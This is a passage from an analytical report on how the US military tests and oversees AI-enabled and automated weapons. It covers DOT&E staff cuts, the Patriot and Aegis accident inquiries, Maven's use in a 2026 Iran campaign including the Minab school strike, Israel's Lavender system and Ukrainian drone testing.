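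The office puts a programme on the list if it is expensive enough to count as major, if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides or enables a critical combat capability. An AI targeting tool could easily meet the third criterion even if it cost little. The criteria do not exclude software, and the list includes payroll systems and networks for planning cyber operations.

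The lists dated 30 September 2025 and 26 February 2026 both include Collaborative Combat Aircraft and TITAN but not Maven. This is surprising because Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting system, but it may still have been tested. It could be part of another entry, or of a classified programme left off the public list. A service's own test command can also run trials without the office's involvement, and the 18th Airborne Corps has measured Maven's accuracy in its exercises. But if Maven really is off the list, the office doesn't have to approve its test plan or report its performance to Congress.

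Coverage is even thinner for middle-tier acquisition programmes. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, but by February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. The law doesn't explicitly name middle-tier programmes among those the office must oversee. The middle tier is a fast route that AI developers have good reasons to use, so this gap may matter more for AI than for ships.

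### The staff cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the forces. In August the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency had been involved in an internal review of redundancies, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

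By January 2026 the number of posts had recovered to 45. The office then had nearly four programmes on its list for every civilian post, up from about two before the cuts. This measure is rough because some staff do administrative work and the count excludes military personnel. The loss of contractors made the real change larger, while the removal of finished programmes made it smaller.

The cuts were also uneven. According to GAO, land warfare, the group that would cover the hypothetical labelling tool, had 19 posts in May 2025, four in June and five the following January. Cyber assessment went from ten posts to five and then up to nine. (GAO's May figures for the separate areas add up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because they leave out units that the office abolished.) One of the two directorates that disappeared had handled policy and emerging technologies.

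There is a reasonable case for a smaller office. The services' own test commands run most operational tests, and the office's main job is to approve their plans and write an independent report. A second layer of review costs money and can hold up a useful weapon. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Hegseth made the broader argument in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

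That argument works if troops are safer with a less-tested weapon now than with a better-tested one later. Sometimes they will be, but somebody has to estimate both the risk of waiting and the operational risk of using a faulty weapon, and the test office measures the second. The services' test commands can measure it too, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapon, as was the case with the Sergeant York.

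The office's "action officers", who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. People whose colleagues have just lost their jobs can be expected to say this, so their opinion alone isn't conclusive. But GAO also found that staff lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

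The reorganisation also removed the senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Less senior staff took over their roles in addition to their own work. A programme's leaders may find it easier to overrule these lower-ranking staff in an argument over a test plan. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk rather than a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

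The fiscal 2025 results can't show whether the cuts did any harm. DOT&E dates 23 of the 28 evaluations to May 2025 or earlier, so most of that work came before the reorganisation. Fiscal 2026 will be the first full year with the smaller staff. Even then, a fall in reported faults could mean either better weapons or fewer people looking for them. Comparing the number and depth of the evaluations would help distinguish between these explanations.

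The office plans to rely on a wider range of evidence, including data from contractors' tests, developmental testing, early use and the security accreditation process. It also intends to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data could reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, and would help a small staff cover more programmes. However, readers of future evaluations will need to know how much of the evidence came from the field.

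Testing AI also requires skills in software integration and data analysis, which the office says the Pentagon's test workforce needs. The office plans to study where recent cuts across that workforce have left gaps in emerging technology.

### Who checks the Pentagon's 378 uses of AI

Most military AI is not on the oversight list. In its October 2026 audit, GAO reports that the department had counted 378 AI "use cases", or specific scenarios in which someone uses AI, as of February. Those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. One system can have several uses, so dividing the 173 programmes on the list by the 378 uses would not give the share that the test office oversees. The total also doesn't show how many uses have had an operational test.

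The Pentagon's AI office writes the guidance on responsible AI, while the services and agencies are supposed to carry it out with their own staff and money. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and only three of ten responsible-AI posts were filled. It recommended that the AI office define roles in the forum where officials discuss these issues and decide how often it should meet. Such basic recommendations suggest that the work was still quite loosely organized four years after the plan.

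Filling all ten posts would help, but those officials would still be responsible for both testing and adoption. According to the AI office, its Responsible AI division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to remove policy barriers. Testing and faster adoption are compatible when a tool works, but when a test goes badly, the division has to choose between reporting the failure and meeting its adoption goal.

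The AI office also lost its direct line to the deputy defence secretary in August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. This may bring it closer to technical experts, but a worrying result now goes through one more official before reaching the top of the department.

GAO notes that the January 2026 AI strategy, which also sets targets for speed, directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. This requirement could improve the evidence, but much depends on who chooses the measures, because officials could describe even the number of labels a tool produces per day as an effect on the mission.

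### What Congress has asked for

Congress has responded to the cuts mostly by asking for money and information. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough funding for the test office to carry out its legal duties. This requirement also covers resources for the research centres that support the office. In a letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office on 12 August 2026, members of the two Armed Services Committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements. The signatories oppose the cuts, but they rely heavily on GAO's findings.

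Lawmakers also gave the office 60 days from the 2026 spending act becoming law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. As of May, the office had not done so. In June, GAO said the office was analysing its staff and workload in response to questions from Congress. The letter requested that analysis and any study that had supported the original decision. It also objected that the department had not yet dealt with any of the 13 recommendations from GAO's earlier audit of testing policy.

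The previous year's defence act called for a pilot programme to set up a test and evaluation cell inside the Defense Innovation Unit, which later sought the AI evaluation harness. DOT&E reviewed the unit's draft report in April 2025 and still listed the project as in progress in its annual report. Such a cell could test commercial AI early and quickly, but the unit's job is to get commercial products adopted, so the cell's results would be more convincing if somebody independent checked them.

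GAO made no formal recommendations in its June audit of the test office, but it gave lawmakers several questions to consider: whether to explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes, whether its director has enough control over staffing, and whether the department needs its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's. Requiring that oversight would probably do the most for AI, because programmes could no longer avoid the office's scrutiny just by choosing a faster purchasing route.

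### Public access to the reports

Until the summer of 2026, anyone could read DOT&E's annual reports online. In late July, the office's *Publications* page still listed every report from 2000 to 2025. It also offered a public copy of the oversight list, dated 14 May 2026, and a weekly updated version for holders of a military access card.

On 30 July the office removed the links to the annual reports. According to POGO, the Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". By early August, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* page offered only a list dated 2 July, which readers need the card to access.

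The office already puts sensitive details in classified reports, and it had cleared the annual reports for public release before posting them. An enemy could still learn something from a public report that describes an unreliable infrared pod or a shortage of realistic targets, but removing the links did little to keep the files secret. POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the reports and older lists on the Pentagon's website, and it has published its own copies.

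POGO concludes that the removal also appears to violate two federal laws. One requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that is free of restrictions on distribution. The other requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind on a public website. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth asked for the reports to be restored and gave the department until 26 August to answer.

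The old reports contain few results on AI-enabled systems, so they matter less for AI than the new ones will. Losing access to the current oversight list may matter more than losing the old reports. A programme could join or leave the list in any week, and nobody outside the government without an access card can check whether Maven has been added or TITAN dropped.

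## Accident investigations: the Patriot and Aegis cases

Official test reports contain little about what operators do when an automated system misleads them. Accident inquiries give much more detail, because investigators can question the crew and replay the recorded data. The best-documented cases involve two air-defence systems. US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

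Neither system used modern machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for classifying radar tracks, so these accidents are no guide to how a trained model behaves on unfamiliar images. But the crews had much the same job as the operator of the labelling tool: they had minutes to judge what a computer showed them, with little other information. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) expects AI weapons to inherit such problems because they too will depend on software that contractors write for soldiers.

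### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident.

Before the Tornado took off, ground crew checked its "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a radar's query with a code. As procedures required, they checked only the encrypted code, Mode 4. The equipment then developed a fault, most likely a loss of power, but no warning appeared in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

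At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at the published speed and height. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado's descent met those criteria, so the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew.

The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete loss of power might have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

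The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained and had complied with the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence. But the training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught crews to recognise false alarms. Testers would have had to fly a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters to find the weakness.

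### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

Less than two weeks later, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of its operators after the war. According to Ding, such false tracks could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

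The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor neared the expected position of the ballistic missile, it switched on its seeker, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

A person triggered the launch in both shootdowns. In the first, the crew chose to fire at what they believed was a missile. In the second, an officer triggered the launch unintentionally. Air-defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, people could claim to meet it just by having someone at the console.

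Earlier operational tests probably did not cover the standby arrangement, since commanders had only just adopted it. But a single simulator rehearsal with a false track and a hurried officer could have exposed the danger, because the launch followed directly from how automatic mode worked.

### What the Army already knew

Before Patriot misclassified the Tornado and killed its crew, operational testing had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor added it to operator training, and a test report does not oblige anyone to fix the problems it describes.

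The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, found that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never led to a robust fix.

According to Hawley, the trouble with automatic mode began when engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse with one another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not react fast enough to Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, then reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley warned about this reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people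 developing the system and its training.

During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to Ding, the software's timing had become less precise during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Testers could have checked that assumption by having an ordinary crew run a battery for as long as it would in a war.

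Tests with ordinary friendly flights would have been unlikely to reveal the 2003 Patriot failures. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. If every sortie carried the same risk, a test with 1,000 friendly sorties would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown. For a 95 per cent chance, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties, more than the coalition flew in the campaign. They could have learned much more from a few runs with simulated launches in which they turned off an aircraft's IFF and cut the battery's link to headquarters.

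### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. According to Ding, four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's data contradicted this report. The table combines the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

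| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | Slow | That of a fighter jet |
| IFF | A civilian code from the airliner and a military code from an aircraft on the ground | Both codes came from the approaching aircraft |
| Purpose | A flight along a civilian air corridor | A possible attack on the ship |

The IFF error was easy to make because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code. The officer in charge of air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner had left late.

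Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators rather than Aegis. In approving the findings, the defence secretary wrote that an administrative censure should be withdrawn, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

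Later critics argued that accurate data were not enough. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work this out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had served on warships in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up shouting at his boss about it.

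The crew may also have read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the computer replaced the airliner's track number with one that another American ship had entered, then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who looked up the old number would have seen data for an aircraft that really was descending. A third possibility is that somebody read out the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

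Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If stress distorted what the crew saw, they needed harder training. If they misread the altitude figures, an arrow showing climb or descent might have been enough. If the track number changed, the computer should have alerted them. The Navy could reasonably have made all three changes, but the accident alone does not show which one would have saved the airliner.

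### Why the Aegis tests did not catch it

Aegis had been through operational tests, and the test office had told Congress in 1986 that they were adequate. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) found that the evidence did not support that claim. GAO published its review three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its fieldwork in March, so the auditors were not trying to explain the accident.

They found that crews in tests at sea could roughly predict when an attack would come, from where and with what. Aircraft dropped radar-confusing chaff and left the area just before each jamming test. Crews received intelligence notices, along with test notices that gave the time to within six to eight hours. Safety rules and the shape of the range limited the drones playing the attackers to one predictable sector. Navy testers admitted that it took no "mental magician" to know the direction.

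The testers argued that these clues did not matter because Aegis could run automatically. That would be fair if the tests only had to show whether the missiles could hit the drones, but on 3 July people were interpreting the data, and the tests had given them little practice in handling surprises. GAO's public account also describes no neutral aircraft that a crew had to recognise and leave alone, although GAO removed classified passages about the targets.

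Like Aegis, other weapons were tested under unrealistic conditions. In *Weapons Testing*, testimony to Congress on the same GAO review, Chelimsky (1988) reported that five of six weapons had gone through operational tests with too little realistic stress on personnel. The results tended to make the weapons look better than they would be in combat. GAO had warned in an earlier report that both the Aegis cruiser and Patriot would be deployed without fully demonstrating their capabilities in representative combat conditions, because the services lacked realistic targets and simulated enemy jammers.

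A better test could have put a crew in a dark control room, had them fight off boats and then sent a late airliner towards the ship. Aegis records its data, so testers could have compared what the crew reported with what the system showed. If crews misjudged climb or descent in one run in ten, 30 independent runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one such error. Engineers might have found the altitude problem without a ship, by seating sailors at a prototype display, keeping them busy and asking whether an aircraft was climbing.

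### What accident inquiries cannot show

Investigators study the cases that went wrong, but the Defense Science Board reports that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. An army that considered only the shootdowns of friendly aircraft might slow its crews down so much that real missiles got through. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack because people could not keep up.

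Accidents also give no useful failure rate unless somebody counts the events that went right. Patriot hit friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, which measures how often a launch was a mistake. It hit them in only about one of every 20,000 coalition sorties, which measures the risk to a pilot. Testers studying human supervision would most want to know how often the system misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire, but neither figure shows this.

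An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18, because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Hindsight may also make Hawley's own predictions look better than they were. A member of the investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened, but people rarely go back to warnings that came to nothing. Hawley concedes that specialists can predict the kinds of errors operators will make much better than their timing or number.

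An inquiry's findings also depend on where investigators look. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. He argues that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators who would rather not implicate senior purchasing officials. He thinks the underlying fault was that developers heard from operators only when the design was nearly finished. The Patriot and Aegis histories support this, but he studied only three accidents and one success, the software that scheduled the 2021 Kabul airlift. He did not count how many systems developed with such late input from operators have worked safely.

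Some causes lie outside the automated system, such as the missing codes in Kuwait, or the outdated intelligence that Kane and Chaudhry mention in connection with the 2026 US strike on an Iranian school. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and a working IFF would have prevented the engagement regardless of how much the crew trusted their computer.

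People who cite an accident may also oversimplify its lesson. Kane and Chaudhry use Patriot as a warning about language models, and write that the Defense Science Board found operators had no way to question the sensor data. The board's public summary makes a weaker claim. It describes largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software, and recommends more operator control. The argument about language models doesn't depend on the stronger claim. The 2003 crews are evidence that people under threat can defer to a machine, as participants do in laboratory studies of automation bias, though training also contributed to the Patriot crew's deference.

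### What changed, and whether it lasted

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, responded immediately in 2003 by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. According to Hawley, Patriot units still needed Air Force approval for every shot in 2017.

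Britain's remedies were more specific. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended two measures that did not depend on Patriot crews becoming more sceptical. Every aircraft would test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations in May 2004.

The Army added checks to its firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. In its 2005 assessment of Patriot, DOT&E said that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Including friendly aircraft matters because crews that train mostly against attackers learn to expect them, and the Defense Science Board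 put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq at 4,000 to one.

These changes only partly lasted. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that its personnel system still reassigned operators before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

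Poor displays contributed to another Navy disaster 29 years after the Vincennes. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines. Ding reports that the Navy had modernised the ship's touch-screen controls without consulting its own human-factors specialists. Ships' crews surveyed by the Navy after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

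## What use in war shows

After the Patriot and Vincennes accidents, investigators questioned the crews, replayed the recorded data and published much of what they found. Recent wars have involved many more AI-assisted decisions, but no army has published a comparable record. Most public information comes from officials describing their own success, or from officers who spoke to reporters anonymously. There is very little measured data, such as the share of a system's identifications that were correct.

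### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude was only one part of a larger system, as Defense One (2026) points out, so a wrong target could also come from the image-recognition models or an old database.

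The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry give the same number as a count of strikes, which is a different measure because one target can be struck several times. Both counts average about 340 a day.

Officials have cited these figures as proof that Maven works. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the result "magic on the battlefield" at a conference in September. Another official said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. These figures measure speed, scale and popularity. They don't show how often targets were misidentified, since the total of 13,000 would be the same if one target in twenty had been a civilian site such as a farm.

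Much less is publicly known about how operators reviewed the recommendations. American targeting doctrine requires staff to positively identify a target, weigh the expected civilian harm against military necessity and obtain a legal review before a commander approves the strike. The Pentagon has not published how long these steps took during the campaign or how many of Maven's recommendations the officers rejected.

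Each of the 1,000 targets could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, the average if they were handled one at a time over 24 hours, because many people worked on targets at the same time and staff can study a fixed site, such as a naval base, years before a war. The use of a site studied years earlier may have changed, so the most important question is how much time anyone had to recheck it.

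There is no public accuracy record for the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry say that even people inside the programme don't know how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Outsiders can't confirm this because a classified count may exist, but officials have not cited one when praising the system.

The system has also changed since the campaign. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found another model, Grok, much faster. A faster model that users like may still make more mistakes. What staff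 learned about Claude's typical errors during the campaign may not apply to its replacements.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from Amnesty International's 156 to Iranian state media's 182.

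The most authoritative findings on responsibility come from the UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission also concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. But American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and a meeting, which limited what the mission could learn about how staff had chosen the target.

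The Pentagon's investigators could learn this, but the Pentagon had not published their findings by 23 October. The head of Central Command had publicly told Congress only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The cause is therefore known mainly from anonymous sources, who broadly agree that American records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

The records had once been correct. According to an Amnesty analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

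Staff had at least two chances to catch the mistake. Years before the strike, an American analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times report. The targeting databases also contained warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

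Outdated intelligence is therefore a more likely cause than a specific AI error, such as a model mistaking a playground for a parade ground. Kane and Chaudhry reach the same conclusion. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources say that people had chosen the fixed site in advance. Militaries can make this mistake without any AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff relied on outdated maps and databases.

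AI may still have played a part. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes relays them, said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. If this account is right, the software turned an old mistake in the records into a recommendation, and some staff may have assumed from it that somebody had checked the site.

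The same sources said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Congress had created a Pentagon office for this work, but Hegseth had sharply scaled it back, according to Michigan Public (2026).

An exercise could have revealed this, but a test of Maven's image recognition would not have, because the models could have identified every object correctly while the database was wrong about what the building was for. For the exercise, testers could add to a practice database 20 sites whose use has changed since their last entry, and make newer satellite images available to anyone who looks. They would then give the staff a few hours to produce a first-day target list, and count how many of the 20 reach the commander. They would also see whether commanders in a hurry override warnings about old data.

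David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and nobody has reported that the software ordered the attack. What that person knew matters more, because an officer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to refuse.

The military was also slow to share the lessons. Analysts normally assess a strike's damage in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the missile hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said this stage, which almost always follows a noteworthy strike, had not begun by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to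 a handful of officers, even though it could have helped other commanders who were still launching strikes.

An American official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further study. An investigation is a reasonable way to establish blame, but a commander choosing targets in April needed to know about the old records at the time.

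### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known figures for how long people spend reviewing an AI system's output in war come from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a news outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported on Lavender, software that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants, officers estimated its error rate at 10 per cent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

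According to the magazine, the error rate came from a manual check early in the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people flagged by Lavender and judged that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then authorised much wider use of Lavender's lists.

Random sampling is a sound method, and few other figures about AI in combat are based on it. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 14 per cent. Among 37,000 flagged people, that would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 were wrongly flagged.

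The standard the staff checked the results against is a bigger problem than the sample size. If they relied on the same intelligence files as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. The error rate also depends on how they defined a militant, because a definition that included anyone who had once helped an armed group would give a different rate from one limited to fighters.

The estimate also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. The officers told the magazine that the number of people on the list depended on the score at which the army counted someone as a militant. Lowering that threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so more than 10 per cent of those added would probably be misidentified.

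At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names Lavender flagged in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Some officers said they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man who had never belonged to an armed group. If most of the people flagged by mistake were men, the review would have missed most of the errors.

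The Israeli military denied central parts of the report. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without seeing it. They conflict less over the review, and could both be true, because the military described what its rules required while the officers gave their own account of what they did. Records of how long each review took, and how often reviewers rejected a name, would help show how the review worked in practice, but the military has not published any.

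The reporting is therefore serious evidence that some reviews were very brief, but it doesn't establish how long reviews usually took. Six officers' accounts can't cover every unit, and people who approach a journalist may be those most troubled by what they saw. The Israeli experiments that found no automation bias don't refute the officers' account, because the participants were not under pressure to supply targets in a war.

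Even less is publicly known about Gospel, another Israeli system that recommends targets. Kreps notes that public reporting does not make clear what data Gospel uses. If investigators can't trace which data led to a recommendation, they will struggle to explain a wrong strike.

### Testing at the front in Ukraine

In Ukraine, developers can learn from users within days. Kreps describes how they updated Delta, a system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, while units were fighting with it. They added features such as automated target recognition, and commanders received updates in days instead of months. Advocates of early fielding want this kind of fast correction, but it also means that a unit in combat may be the first to discover that an update has broken something.

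Some of the feedback comes through official schemes. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies. A company sends its equipment and trains the users online, then Ukrainian forces try the equipment and report back. The manufacturer can learn a great deal from this, but another country considering the equipment may see only the results the manufacturer chooses to quote.

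Ukraine also rewards drone units with points for the targets they hit. Units upload video of each strike, officials verify it, and the units spend their points on new drones and other equipment. The scheme has produced a large collection of verified strikes, more than either the United States or Israel has described in public. But units get nothing for uploading misses, so the videos can show how many vehicles a type of drone has hit but not its hit rate, which also requires the number of drones launched.

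Misses matter particularly for AI guidance, which is meant to help when jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. In a common design, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the software steers the drone over the last stretch. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

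If that estimate is roughly right, the benefit is very large. However, it does not come from a controlled trial, and a single range can't cover every kind of jamming and target. No published trial appears to have compared guided and unguided drones under measured levels of jamming at the front.

Livingstone reports a less favourable figure from a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The figure is also unaudited, though a developer has little reason to understate the technology's abilities. It is compatible with Bondar's estimate, which is for steering towards a target that a pilot has already found. If software finds 45 per cent of targets and hits 75 per cent of those, it will hit only about 34 per cent of all targets without a pilot's help.

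Jamming also makes the results hard to count. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Video shows 40 hits and 20 misses, and the other 40 drones lose their video link before the end. Counting only the flights with a known result gives a hit rate of 67 per cent. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if every drone that lost its link missed, to 80 per cent, if every one hit. The 40 unknown flights are also the ones in which the software had to work without a pilot, so they matter most for judging it. The unit could find out how many of them ended by sending a second drone to watch from outside the jammed area.

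### Is combat the best test?

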